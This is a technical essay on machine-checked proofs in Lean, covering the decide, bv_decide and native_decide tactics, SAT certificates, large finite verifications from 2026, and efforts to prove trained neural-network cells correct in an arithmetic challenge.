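The function `of_decide_eq_true` turns a proof that the procedure returns true into a proof of the theorem. The proof term passes it `Eq.refl true`, which only proves that true equals true. The kernel accepts this if the procedure evaluates to `true`, so it has to run the procedure. For the inputs 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 2, the hidden units give 102 and 0, and the output is 103 × 102 = 10,506. This exceeds 5,000, so the cell's carry is true. The specification also gives true, because the first two bits are both 1. The kernel does the same for the other seven inputs. The proof term doesn't list the cases, so its length doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

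If someone changed the threshold to 11,000, the cell would never carry, and Lean would report that the statement is false but would not identify which input fails.

By default, Lean runs the procedure twice, first in the elaborator, which turns a user's text into complete terms, and then in the kernel. The option `decide +kernel` skips the first run. Kyle Miller explains in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that the kernel also ignores the settings that stop the elaborator from expanding certain definitions.

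Some correct functions won't run this way. Lean accepts a recursive function only if it is sure to finish. This is obvious when each call works on a smaller piece of the input, but other functions need a separate proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, `decide` may get stuck on those functions because it would have to evaluate the proof too. The behaviour also varies between versions. In a 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Joseph Tooby-Smith gave a one-line example, a search over seven numbers, that `decide +kernel` could prove in a preview of Lean 4.27.0 but not in 4.26.0.

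### Checkers and certificates

The procedure that Lean assembles makes no use of what a person knows about the problem. A user can instead write a checker, a program that returns true or false, and prove once that the statement holds whenever the program returns true. For cells with the same structure as this one, the soundness theorem could be

```
theorem check_sound (w : Weights) (h : check w = true) :
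    ∀ a b c : Bool, cellWith w a b c = spec a b c
```

where `Weights` is a record of the cell's numbers. Each new cell then needs only an evaluation of `check w`, which the kernel can do with `decide`. The checker doesn't have to try all eight inputs. In the trained cell, the second unit starts later than the first and has a smaller output weight, 101 against 103, so the output never falls as the sum rises. A checker can confirm those two facts and then compute two outputs, 206 at a sum of 1 and 10,506 at a sum of 2. The threshold lies between them, so every carry is correct.

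Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. An outside program can then do the search and produce a certificate for the checker to read. For linear inequalities, the certificate can be a list of multipliers. Suppose the claim is that the trained cell's output is at most 0.5 for every real s from 0 to 1, which no list of cases could cover. When only the first unit is active, a violation would need

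$$s \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.03\,(s-0.98) > 0.5$$

Multiplying the first inequality by 1.03 shows that 1.03s is at most 1.03, but the second requires 1.03s to be more than 1.5094, so no s satisfies both. The certificate is the multiplier 1.03, and checking it takes very little arithmetic.

SAT solvers search for assignments to variables that can only be true or false. They receive a formula as a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its conditions to hold. The following four clauses can't all hold:

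1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate in the LRAT format proves in two steps that no assignment satisfies all four clauses. The first step adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. The second step cites the new clause together with clauses 3 and 4. With x true, clause 3 makes y true, which makes clause 4 false, so no assignment is left. The checker never searches, because each step lists the clauses it needs. The added clause "x" rules out half of all assignments at once. Adding clauses like this is how a SAT solver can settle a problem with too many assignments to list.

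### How `bv_decide` uses a SAT solver

The tactic `bv_decide` applies this method to Booleans and fixed-width binary numbers. It was added in Lean 4.12.0, and Lean (2024) gives the example of an Amazon Web Services project that verifies cryptographic code in ARM assembly. According to Lean's documentation, the tactic assumes that the goal is false and turns this assumption into a circuit of simple logic gates, using a translation that Lean's developers have proved correct. It then converts the circuit into clauses and runs CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, outside Lean. If the solver finds an assignment that satisfies the clauses, the tactic stops and presents it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver returns an LRAT certificate, which is verified by a checker proved sound in Lean.

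The adding cell would need a small change to use 16-bit integers, because `bv_decide` doesn't handle unbounded ones. Sixteen bits are enough, since the largest number that occurs is 103 × 202 = 20,806 and signed 16-bit numbers go up to 32,767. The user would also have to prove that the 16-bit cell agrees with the integer one. This extra work isn't worthwhile for eight inputs, but a claim about two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ cases, and `bv_decide` may still prove it.

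A bug in CaDiCaL can't produce a false theorem here, because the checker would reject the faulty certificate. However, Lean runs the checker as compiled machine code, and the kernel doesn't repeat the computation.

### Compiled evaluation

The tactic `native_decide`, also available as `decide +native`, compiles the decision procedure and runs it. This gives the kernel no proof to check, so Lean records the result as an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. Up to version 4.28, every such proof relied on one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each computation. The new axiom's name includes the name of the theorem it belongs to, and a user can click on it to find the tactic that added it (Breitner, 2026, *Heads up*). `bv_decide` works the same way. Its preparatory steps are up to six times faster as of version 4.34.0 (The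 Lean Language Reference, 2026, *Lean 4.34.0*).

Compiled code is much faster than the kernel. Fichte and Szeider (2026) checked the same 99-step refutation both ways in *count-catcher*, a tool that turns certificates into Lean theorems. The kernel took 24 seconds and compiled code took 16 milliseconds. On a slightly larger problem of the same kind, the kernel used more than 64 GB of memory.

Compiled code and the kernel may disagree, which can make false statements provable. Irving (2025) found a case with 64-bit numbers. Storing 2⁶⁴ in 64 bits wraps round to 0, so subtracting 1 gives 2⁶⁴ − 1. The kernel computed this value, but compiled code computed 1. By combining a `decide +kernel` proof with a `native_decide` proof, Irving obtained a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. A developer fixed the bug within hours.

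| Method | What runs | Cost | Axioms it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | the elaborator, then the kernel | slow, and memory can run out | none |
| `decide +kernel` | the kernel | one evaluation instead of two | none |
| Checker proved sound | the kernel, or compiled code | one soundness proof, then less work per case | none in the kernel, one per compiled run |
| External certificate | a search program outside Lean, then a checker inside it | the search, and sometimes terabytes of data | none in the kernel, one per compiled run |
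| `bv_decide` | CaDiCaL, then a compiled checker | mostly depends on the SAT search | one per compiled run |
| `native_decide` | compiled code | hundreds of times faster than the kernel, or more | one per compiled run |

Ordinary Lean proofs may also depend on three standard axioms of its logic, named `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

### The cost of trying every input

With n input bits there are 2ⁿ cases, so each extra bit doubles the work. The times below are illustrative, based on an assumed one millisecond per case for the kernel and one microsecond for compiled code.

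| Input bits | Cases | Kernel | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 milliseconds | 8 microseconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years | 13 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years | 585,000 years |

Making the check a thousand times faster lets it cover inputs only about ten bits longer in the same time. The running time also depends on the work per input, which is four multiplications for the cell and far more for a transformer.

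Symmetry and monotonicity can reduce the number of cases to check. A version of the adding cell with 64 input bits would have 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, but its output depends only on the sum of the bits, which leaves 65 cases. Because the output never falls as the sum rises, checking sums of 1 and 2 is enough. Together with a short general proof, those two computations show that the cell detects "at least two ones" among any number of bits.

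Several mathematics papers from 2026 used such methods on a large scale in Lean. They give an idea of how much finite checking is possible, though they are not about neural networks.

### Splitting a check that runs out of memory

A whole number is powerful if each of its prime factors appears at least twice, as in 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3². *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) proves that no three consecutive numbers below 10¹⁴ are all powerful. A single `decide` took 12.6 seconds for numbers up to 10⁸ but failed at 10⁹ because the kernel keeps the whole computation in memory.

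They therefore divided the range into 3,204 intervals and ran each check in its own process, which frees the memory afterwards. The check for the first interval looks like this, with the names shortened:

```
theorem chunk_0000 :
    check 1 10310522 2500 table [25, 70225] = true := by
  decide +kernel
```

The kernel confirms that the interval contains 2,500 odd powerful numbers, and that only two pairs of them differ by 2, those starting at 25 and 70,225. A Python program had calculated these expected values separately. One general theorem states what a successful check implies, and another establishes that the intervals leave no gaps. Each check extends slightly past the end of its interval, so it can't miss a pair that crosses a boundary.

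Splitting only keeps memory under control; lemmas reduced the total work. If a triple began with an even number, one of its two even members would be divisible by 2 exactly once and so not be powerful. The first and last numbers are therefore both odd. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, so the checker can generate all of them, about eight million, instead of testing 10¹⁴ numbers. Only seven pairs are 2 apart, and the number between each pair is not powerful because some prime divides it exactly once. For 25 and 27, that number is 26 = 2 × 13.

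The kernel needed about 30 CPU-hours and at most 6.9 GB of memory per process. A first version, without a shared table of possible values of b, took 57,652 seconds to reach 10¹². With the table, the same checks took 2,422 seconds. Mian and Siddique had to rewrite standard functions such as the integer square root with a counter that decreases at every step, so that the kernel could evaluate them. A script once reported a failed check as a success. This error could have wasted time but couldn't have produced the final theorem, which requires the check itself to succeed.

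An earlier search without a formal proof reached 10²², so kernel checking covered a much smaller range. But eight million generated numbers is far more than the 12,769 input pairs of addition modulo 113, so the number of cases wouldn't prevent a kernel check of that network. The difficulties are softmax and the size of the computation for each pair.

### Symmetry and better lemmas

The textbook method for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices uses 27 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1976 Laderman found a way to do it with 23. Tomar (2026) proved in *The Rank of 3 × 3 Matrix Multiplication over F_2 Is 23* that 22 are not enough when all arithmetic is modulo 2.

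Each multiplication in such a method involves a nonzero 3 × 3 matrix of zeros and ones that marks which entries of the first input to add. There are 511 of these matrices, and about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 different ones. A group of 56,448 symmetries turns one valid method into another, so only one among choices related by symmetry needs checking. That still leaves at least 4 × 10³³ choices. Lemmas about how many of the matrices can lie in certain subspaces ruled out nearly all of these choices. The remaining 75,327,600 were few enough for a program to refute one by one.

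Tomar produced two Lean proofs of the result:

| | With compiled checks | Kernel only |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 478,000 vCPU-hours | 530,000 vCPU-hours |
| Pieces | 4,381,024 batches | 14.2 million modules |
| Axioms beyond the three standard ones | 4,381,047 | 0 |
| Steps in the largest enumeration | 738 billion | 61 billion |

A vCPU is a share of a rented processor, and 530,000 hours is about 60 years on one of them. Although the totals are similar, Tomar found compiled checks to be 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel's. The 738-billion-step enumeration was too large for the kernel, so the second proof replaces it by a lemma with a short proof and by two enumerations that together are a tenth of the size.

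Another weakness of the compiled proof was that Lean finds compiled code by name without checking that it comes from the current definitions. Tomar compiled a toy checker, changed its definition, and got Lean to accept a proof of `False`. To prevent this in the real proof, each batch records hashes of the compiled files it used.

Checking either proof again would be a large project. The certificates for the compiled proof came to about 13 terabytes, and Tomar deleted nearly all of them after use. Many of the kernel proof's intermediate files are also missing. In a random sample of 9,165 parts of that proof, 5,912 passed a second check, none failed, and the other 3,253 couldn't be rechecked without regenerating missing files.

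For a weaker result, that at least 21 multiplications are necessary, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, avoided the final enumeration altogether. An earlier proof had gone through the remaining configurations exhaustively, whereas theirs derives an algebraic contradiction. The finite calculations that they still needed use small certificates. One of these concerns a restricted version of the problem that needs r multiplications. It lists 18 known inequalities with a multiplier for each, and adding them up gives

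$$4r \le 32r - 480$$

so r is at least 480/28, or about 17.1, and therefore at least 18. This is the same kind of argument as the multiplier 1.03 for the adding cell.

### Counting cases without listing them

A Latin square of order 8 is an 8 × 8 grid in which every row and column contains each of eight symbols once. There are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them, far too many to list. Fichte and Szeider proved this count in Lean. They described the squares with a logical formula and used a program, d4, to rewrite the formula as a circuit that makes counting easy.

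For example, the adding cell's carry is 1 if a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, which can happen in three ways, or if a is 0 and both b and c are 1, which can happen in one. These cases don't overlap, so the carry is 1 for 3 + 1 = 4 inputs. For a large formula, the certificate has to show that the circuit is equivalent to the original formula and that the circuit's alternatives never overlap. An LRAT refutation establishes one direction of the equivalence, and checkers proved sound in Lean verify the other direction and the absence of overlap.

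Fichte and Szeider used symmetry to split the counting of Latin squares into 737 separate counts. The certificates totaled 7.9 terabytes, and checking them all in Lean with compiled code took about 90 hours. They split even the order 7 problem, because generating a single certificate for it had exceeded 64 GB of memory.

They also tried 180 formulas from a 2022 competition for counting programs. Under their standard time limits, 96 became theorems. All but one of the failures occurred before Lean received a certificate, and the exception was a 126.9 GB certificate that timed out, so generating certificates was a bigger obstacle than checking them. If someone expressed a circuit and its specification as a logical formula, the same method could count exactly how many inputs the circuit gets wrong.

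### When a solver only says "no counterexample"

For the adding cell's eight inputs, `decide` is a better choice than an SMT solver that reports no counterexample without giving a proof. Relying on that report means trusting both the solver and the program that translated the cell into a query. With `decide`, the kernel evaluates the definitions that appear in the theorem, so neither is involved.

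Even programs much simpler than a solver can have bugs. Fichte and Szeider compared their tool with an existing checker for the same certificates, written in C without a correctness proof. The C checker gave the wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates because it simplified fractions incorrectly, which a one-line change fixed. A verified checker got all 91 right, although its proof turned out to depend on two unproved lemmas.

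For larger circuits, a solver's answer alone may be all that is feasible, and it is still much stronger evidence than random testing. A Lean theorem also has the practical advantage that other proofs can use it. For example, the theorem about a single column of binary digits can serve as one step in a proof about numbers of any length, whereas a solver's answer would first have to be added to Lean as an axiom.

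## Extending a checked step to inputs of any length

The kernel can check all eight inputs of the adding cell, but one cell adds only a single column. Longer numbers need a chain of cells, and no kernel could try all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers. A proof by induction instead uses the eight checked cases to show that a chain of any length adds correctly.

### The induction

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. In column i, let a_i and b_i be the two input digits, c_i the incoming carry and s_i the digit that the cell writes. The eight checks establish that s_i and c_{i+1} are always 0 or 1 and that

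$$a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_{i+1}$$

Now let A_i be the number formed by the lowest i digits of the first input, and define B_i for the second input and S_i for the output in the same way. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true after every step. Here it is

$$S_i + 2^i c_i = A_i + B_i$$

Before the first column all four quantities are zero, so the invariant holds. If it holds at column i, then adding one more column gives

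$$\begin{aligned} S_{i+1} + 2^{i+1}c_{i+1} &= S_i + 2^i(s_i + 2c_{i+1}) \\ &= S_i + 2^i(a_i + b_i + c_i) \\ &= (A_i + B_i) + 2^i a_i + 2^i b_i \\ &= A_{i+1} + B_{i+1} \end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the checked property of the cell, and the third uses the invariant at column i. For example, to add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), the first column writes 0 and carries 1, and 0 + 2 × 1 equals 1 + 1. The second column also writes 0 and carries 1, and 0 + 4 × 1 equals 3 + 1. The third column writes 1, which gives 100, or 4.

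In Lean, a list can hold the digit pairs, lowest column first. If `cell` gives the decoded carry and `digit` the decoded sum digit, the chain and its theorem could be:

```
def value : List Bool → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => x.toNat + 2 * value xs

def addBits : List (Bool × Bool) → Bool → List Bool
  | [], c => [c]
  | (a, b) :: rest, c => digit a b c :: addBits rest (cell a b c)

theorem addBits_correct (l : List (Bool × Bool)) (c : Bool) :
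    value (addBits l c) =
      value (l.map Prod.fst) + value (l.map Prod.snd) + c.toNat
```

The function `value` turns a list of digits into a number. `decide` can prove the equation for a single cell, and a short induction over the list then proves the theorem for lists of any length. The kernel's work doesn't grow with the size of the numbers that someone later adds. The type `Bool` also guarantees that every digit is 0 or 1, which the equation alone does not.

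Hardware engineers have long used this argument for adders made of logic gates. The documentation of Imandra, another tool for machine-checked proof, includes a theorem that a chain of gate-level adders of any width gives the correct sum if the two inputs have the same length.

### Passing on the raw carry

The Lean theorem describes a chain that decodes every carry to 0 or 1 before passing it on. A plain ReLU network made of the same cells would pass on the raw number, so the theorem would not apply to it.

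To see what can go wrong, suppose that exactly one of the two digits is 1 in every column, as in 0101 + 1010. There should never be a carry. If the raw carry coming into a column is x, the sum is 1 + x, and the trained cell outputs

$$1.03\,(1 + x - 0.98) = 1.03x + 0.0206$$

Each column therefore enlarges the error it receives by 3% and adds 0.0206 to it. Starting from a carry of 0, the raw carry after n columns is

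$$x_n = \frac{0.0206}{0.03}\,(1.03^n - 1)$$

The carry reaches 0.236 after 10 columns, 0.482 after 18 and 0.517 after 19. The last value is above the threshold of 0.5, so it counts as a carry when there should be none. After 31 columns the raw carry passes 1.02, where the second ReLU unit starts to cancel the growth, and it then settles at about 1.07. A genuine carry has about the same value, so the two cannot be distinguished later in the chain. All eight local checks pass for this cell because they cover only carries of exactly 0 or 1, and the second column already receives 0.0206.

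Checking the invariant on the raw numbers would not reveal the fault. If the network computes each digit as the column's sum minus twice the raw carry, the equation for one column holds by definition, so the invariant holds exactly at every length. But in the eighteenth column the raw digit is 0.484, which a threshold of 0.5 turns into 0 instead of 1.

A column with two zeros resets a small error, so only a long run without such a column causes trouble. The run can be a little shorter if it follows a genuine carry, because the carry leaves a remainder of about 0.1 when it ends. By a rough count, one in 5,000 random pairs of 64-digit numbers contains a long enough run, so a few hundred random tests would probably miss the problem.

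A gentler slope would not help. If the first weight were 0.95 instead of 1.03, the false carry in this example would level off at 0.38, safely below the threshold. But a genuine carry travelling through the same columns would shrink toward 0.38 too, and after about 32 columns it would be lost. The cell has to push values near 0 toward 0 and values near 1 toward 1, and these two ReLU units do that:

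$$\text{steep}(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2s-2.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s-3.5)$$

The outgoing carry is exactly 0 for every sum up to 1.25 and exactly 1 for every sum from 1.75 upward. If the incoming carry is within 0.25 of the right value, the outgoing carry is exactly right, so a chain of these cells works at any length without decoding between cells. The local theorem is harder to prove, however, because it has to cover two intervals of real carries instead of two values, which requires a proof with inequalities instead of a list of cases.

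There are two ways to make a checked step composable. The surrounding program can decode the value between steps, or a proof can show that the step keeps errors within a fixed range. Both methods appear in work on trained networks.

### The SAIR Modular Arithmetic Challenge

In June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao announced a competition that happens to suit the first approach (Tao 2026, *Modular Arithmetic Challenge*). Entrants submit a neural network with fixed weights that multiplies two numbers modulo a prime of up to about a thousand digits. Ordinary software does this in one line, but networks trained on the task had struggled beyond small sizes. Entrants may first convert each input into a convenient form, and the weights need not come from training, but the main computation has to be neural. Tao wrote that the organisers did not know what to expect.

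Several entrants have since reported perfect scores. They published the scores themselves, alongside their models, and measured most of the scores with the competition's open-source scoring program. The scored problems come in ten tiers of increasing size, up to primes of 2,048 bits (617 decimal digits). An unscored tier 0 tests multiplication with a modulus too large to affect the product.

*mac-3* is the entry most like the adding cell. It has two trained ReLU networks, each with 32 hidden units. One adds a column and the other subtracts one, so each has eight possible inputs. The entrants checked all 16 cases, and a fixed program thresholds every output to exactly 0 or 1 before passing it to the next cell. The scores are at least 6.07 away from the decision point, and switching to 16-bit arithmetic moved them by at most about 0.09. The model got all 1,000 scored problems right in 45 seconds.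 Its description gives an argument, but no formal proof, that exact cells remain exact when the program combines them. The induction above proves this for addition.

Modular multiplication also needs a reduction modulo p, and a 2,048-bit sum at every step would send carries through thousands of columns. *mac-3* avoids these long carries with a carry-save representation, which stores the running total as two rows of bits that add up to it. To add a third row, the adding cell writes one digit and one carry for each column. The digits form the new first row, and the carries, shifted left by one place, form the new second row. For example, adding 011 + 011 + 011 gives a digit row of 011 and a carry row of 110, and 3 + 6 = 9. The single-column equation from the induction applies to all columns at once, and no carry moves more than one place.

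*Carry-save Montgomery modular multiplication*, an entry with an accompanying paper from the Recognition Physics Institute (2026), combines the carry-save representation with a method that replaces division by halving. To multiply a by b modulo p, the method goes through the binary digits of a and adds b to a running total whenever the digit is 1. If the total is then odd, it adds p, which makes the total even without changing its remainder modulo p. It then halves the total before moving to the next digit. After n digits the total equals ab/2ⁿ modulo p, and a second pass with a suitable constant removes the factor of 2ⁿ. In carry-save form, each bit's new value depends only on a few nearby bits, so one small cell can handle every position.

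This model has 37,767 parameters in four cells:

| Cell | Parameters | What the entrants enumerated |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the multiplication | 32,800 | 16,384 local patterns, and 16 for the choice of whether to add p |
| Combining the two rows into one number | 3,394 | 16,384 local patterns |
| Comparing the total with p | 291 | 12 transitions |
| Preparing the last subtraction | 1,282 | 8 inputs |

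The first cell stores two trained numbers for each of its 16,400 patterns, so it is literally a lookup table. For the comparison, the entrants enumerated the 12 transitions, then tested complete scans on 800 pairs of numbers. Extending the result from 12 transitions to all 2,048-bit numbers requires another induction, but it is easy because the leftmost position where two numbers differ determines which is larger.

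The entry also includes a component that random tests can't check. The last subtraction is needed only when the total equals the answer plus p. According to the entrants, random inputs never cause this, because it requires an unusually small answer. A comparison cell that never triggered the subtraction would therefore cause no errors on random problems, so the entrants constructed problems with small answers to cover the case.

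### A proved loop around an inexact cell

*NeuralHorner* divides the work differently. Sneiderman (2026), in *NeuralHorner (bitserial-modmul-v8)*, trained a recurrent network with about 471,000 parameters to do an entire step on whole numbers:

$$s' = (2s + d\,x) \bmod p$$

where s is the running total, x is one of the numbers to multiply and d is the next binary digit of the other. A hand-written loop reads the digits from the left. If P is the number formed by the digits read so far, the invariant is that s equals Px modulo p. The next digit changes P to 2P + d, and the step changes s to match.

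Sneiderman reports a machine-checked Lean proof of the integer algorithm. The proof covers the case where every step is exact, but the trained cell is not exact. It answered all the scored problems correctly, and 480 out of 480 on primes it had not seen. On six families of inputs chosen to be difficult, it got 759 out of 768 right, with most of the errors on numbers next to a power of two. Enumeration can't rule out further errors, because the step takes three numbers of up to 2,048 bits each. Inside the step, the network also passes real-valued hidden states from one bit to the next, much as the chain of adding cells passed on its raw carry.

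An earlier and smaller version, *bitserial-modmul-v2*, had the same weakness. It passed on random inputs and failed on structured ones. The gap between algorithm and cell also matters for optimisation. *NeuralHorner v8 compact inference experiment* reuses the trained weights but skips one of the passes through the loop. A theorem about integers would justify this change if the step were exact, but with this cell the original and shortened loops could give different answers.

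### What the entrants checked and what they proved

Exactness at every length requires three things. Each cell has to match its specification on every input it can receive, the loop has to compute the right answer when its steps are exact, and the running program has to give the cells only inputs from the enumerated set. The entries cover these to different degrees:

| Entry | Check of the trained cells | Reported proof about the loop |
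|---|---|---|
| *mac-3* | all 16 cases | none |
| *Carry-save Montgomery modular multiplication* | all local inputs | a machine-checked induction |
| *NeuralHorner* | tests, with 9 failures in 768 hard cases | a Lean proof of the integer algorithm |
| *Certified-Cell Ladder* | all inputs of six cells | an argument in prose, citing Lean files on related mathematics |
| *Uniform-Transition Learned Modular Arithmetic* | all 15,387 table entries | a Lean development |

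The six cells of *Certified-Cell Ladder* work on 8-bit pieces of a number. One of them takes two such pieces and so has 65,536 possible inputs. When the program loads, it computes each cell's complete table from the weights, and afterwards it only looks up answers. The entrants maintain that this closes the gap left by Sneiderman's proof, since every step of their program applies a cell to an input they have enumerated. This establishes the first and third requirements, provided the program matches their description. The second requirement still depends on the hand-written schedule, which doubles, adds and subtracts in a fixed order. The Lean files they cite cover matters such as the number of steps in a binary method, not this program.

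The Lean work is the least documented part of these entries. The carry-save entry gives a file name for its induction, `CarrySaveValueInduction.lean`, and the uniform-transition entry mentions a Lean development without describing its theorems. No entry's description quotes a theorem or claims that trained weights appear in one. The descriptions are consistent with Lean proving that the loop is correct if every step is exact, and Python programs establishing that the steps are exact. If so, nobody has yet combined the two results in a single kernel-checked statement about the trained weights.

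Joining them looks feasible. Someone would have to copy the weights or the resulting tables into Lean, have the kernel compare about 33,000 entries with the specification, and use the result as the induction step. The kernel check of powerful numbers described earlier handled about eight million cases. For *mac-3*, joining them would take only 16 small computations and the proof about the loop.

### How much the cells learned

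The entrants wrote the loops by hand, and several trained their cells on every possible input. In the uniform-transition entry, a training script fills the cells from complete local tables and never uses the answer to a modular multiplication. The carry-save entrants also trained their main cell on its truth table. *Neural Bignum ALU* trains on whole problems when the prime is below 256. There are 995,777 combinations of a prime and two remainders, and it trains a network with about 10.7 million parameters, more than ten per combination, on all of them. It then confirms that the network answers every one correctly.

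None of this weakens the proofs, but it limits what they show about learning. People chose the algorithm for multiplying large numbers, divided it into pieces small enough to tabulate, and used training to fill the tables, so the networks did not find the algorithm themselves. The loop and the weights are so separate that *Learned Modular Arithmetic* runs the uniform-transition weights under a different schedule, which cuts the time from 83.9 to 70.4 seconds.

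To show that the answers come from the weights, several entrants replaced the trained weights with random ones, and accuracy collapsed. The competition's rules use this test, according to the carry-save entry. The test rules out a program that ignores its weights, but any lookup table stored in the weights would also pass. *Certified-Cell Ladder* notes that the organisers had not yet decided whether hand-written loops of this kind are allowed.

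### A controller learned from traces

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, left more for the network to learn. Their network controls an agent on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step the agent reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. A binary addition starts as a row of symbols such as 101+11, which the agent must replace with the sum. They wrote an expert controller with 11 internal states that walks back and forth, adding the digits of the second number to the first number one at a time. The training data include what the expert reads, writes and does, but not its internal states, so the network has to learn its own way to keep track of information such as whether it is carrying a 1.

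In the simplest version, the network's memory is a vector h, and each symbol x has its own three matrices:

$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{write: } \arg\max\, B[x_t]\,h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{move: } \arg\max\, C[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$$

Papazov and colleagues trained 891-parameter networks for binary addition on 25 runs of the expert with numbers of at most three digits. The best networks added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. Adding two such numbers made up entirely of 1s takes 50,070,010 steps, and every write and move matched the expert's. They got similar results for multiplication and for a controller that simulates any Turing machine (a simple general model of a computer) whose description is on the grid.

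### No general test length

Passing a test at 5,000 digits after training on three is impressive, but it does not establish that the controller is correct at 5,001. Nor can an algorithm determine how far to test for every pair of controllers of this kind. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and return a length L such that, if they behave identically on all inputs up to length L, they behave identically on all inputs.

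The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. For any program N, one can build two controllers that respond to an input of length n by simulating n steps of N while taking the same visible actions. If N halts within those steps, the controllers finish with different actions, and otherwise they finish identically. They therefore agree on every input exactly when N never halts. If an algorithm could supply L, one could run both controllers on all inputs up to length L, which takes finite time because every run stops, and so determine whether N ever halts, contradicting Turing's result.

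The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of controllers. It is still possible to prove a particular controller correct, and for simpler machines it is enough to test all inputs up to some fixed length. The chain of adding cells with decoded carries has only two internal states, carry 0 and carry 1, and so does its specification, so together they have at most four combinations of states. If the two ever disagree, the shortest route to a disagreement never repeats a combination, so the disagreement appears within four columns. With raw carries, the chain's internal state is a float32 number with about 4.3 billion possible values, and the same argument only gives a limit of about 8.6 billion columns. The argument fails for the grid, because the agent can store unlimited information there.

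Short training examples have the same weakness. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that copies the expert exactly on every addition of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. No training data within that range could distinguish it from the expert. The trained networks mostly did not learn this kind of rule, even when they were large enough to contain it, and the researchers leave open why.

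### Extracting the controller and proving it correct

To get something they could prove correct, Papazov and colleagues extracted a controller with few states from each trained network. One method runs the network on sample inputs, records the hidden vectors, and joins any two that lie within a distance ε of each other. Each connected group becomes one state. If a state and a symbol lead to several different states, the method merges those states. If a state would need two different actions for the same symbol, the method halves ε and starts again. For binary addition, it produced a 22-state controller from 100 sample inputs, and the controller stopped changing after the fourth sample. Michaud and colleagues similarly turned clusters of hidden states into lookup tables.

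The other method works for a variant of the network in which every column of the matrices is a list of probabilities. Further training with a gradually increasing penalty pushes each column toward a single 1 with 0s elsewhere. Taking the largest entry in each column then gives a controller directly. For binary addition, this controller has 17 states after merging duplicates.

The extracted controllers have 22 and 17 states and the expert has 11, so the proof can't match their states one to one. Papazov and colleagues divide the expert's run into 27 phases, such as walking right to the plus sign or moving a 1 leftward, and list the extracted states that can occur in each. For every symbol that can appear in a phase, the expert and the extracted controller must write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states. A program performs 50 such checks for the 22-state controller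 and 52 for the 17-state one.

The checks are enough only if no other combination of phase and symbol ever occurs. For example, the 22-state controller has a state that it enters just after picking up a 1, and this state has an instruction only for a blank cell. The proof must show that the agent always reads a blank there. It does, because the digit is always at least two columns from the marker that the agent is walking toward. Arguments of this kind rest on an invariant over whole rounds. After the agent has processed k digits of the second number, the running total on the grid is

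$$C_k = A + \sum_{j<k} b_j 2^j$$

where A is the first number. In the proof for binary multiplication, which adds up rows of partial products, the equation for a single column is u + v + c = w + 2c′, the same as for the adding cell.

| Task | Extracted states | Local checks |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22 / 17 | 50 / 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 61 / 52 | 130 / 201 |
| Decimal addition | 52 | 266 |
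| Decimal multiplication | 182 | 1,509 |
| Simulating Turing machines | 44 / 28 | 160 / 162 |

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the method that groups hidden vectors and the second is for the method that sharpens probabilities. All eight proofs cover inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, generated them, and the researchers checked the arguments themselves. The inductions are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and no proof kernel has checked them. This is roughly the reverse of the carry-save entry, whose entrants describe the induction as the machine-checked part. The local checks would be easy to prove with `decide`, but the arguments about where the agent can be on the grid would take longer to formalise.

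### From the extracted controller back to the network

The proofs are about the extracted controllers. To apply them to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need an assumption for each method. When they group hidden vectors, they assume that no further run of the network, on any input, would change the extracted controller. If that is true, the network must always behave like the controller. But this assumption is almost as strong as the conclusion, because it covers the infinitely many runs that nobody has tried. Seeing a controller stop changing after 4 samples, or after 1,870 for decimal multiplication, supports the assumption but does not prove it.

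The assumption for the second method is more informative because it says how much error the network can tolerate. The network decodes its writes and moves, but it passes on its hidden vector raw, as the faulty adding chain did with its carry. Ideally the vector has a 1 in the position of the current state q and 0s elsewhere, written e_q. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the vector is ideal, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. The network always acts like the extracted controller if, for every input and at every step,

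$$\lVert h_t - e_{q_t}\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{with}\qquad \varepsilon + 2\rho < \mu$$

The left side adds up how far each coordinate is from its ideal value. All entries of B and C are between 0 and 1, so this total error can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding affects both scores, so it can reduce the lead by up to another 2ρ. If the lead is still positive, both controllers take the same action and read the same next symbol, and the agreement extends to later steps by induction.

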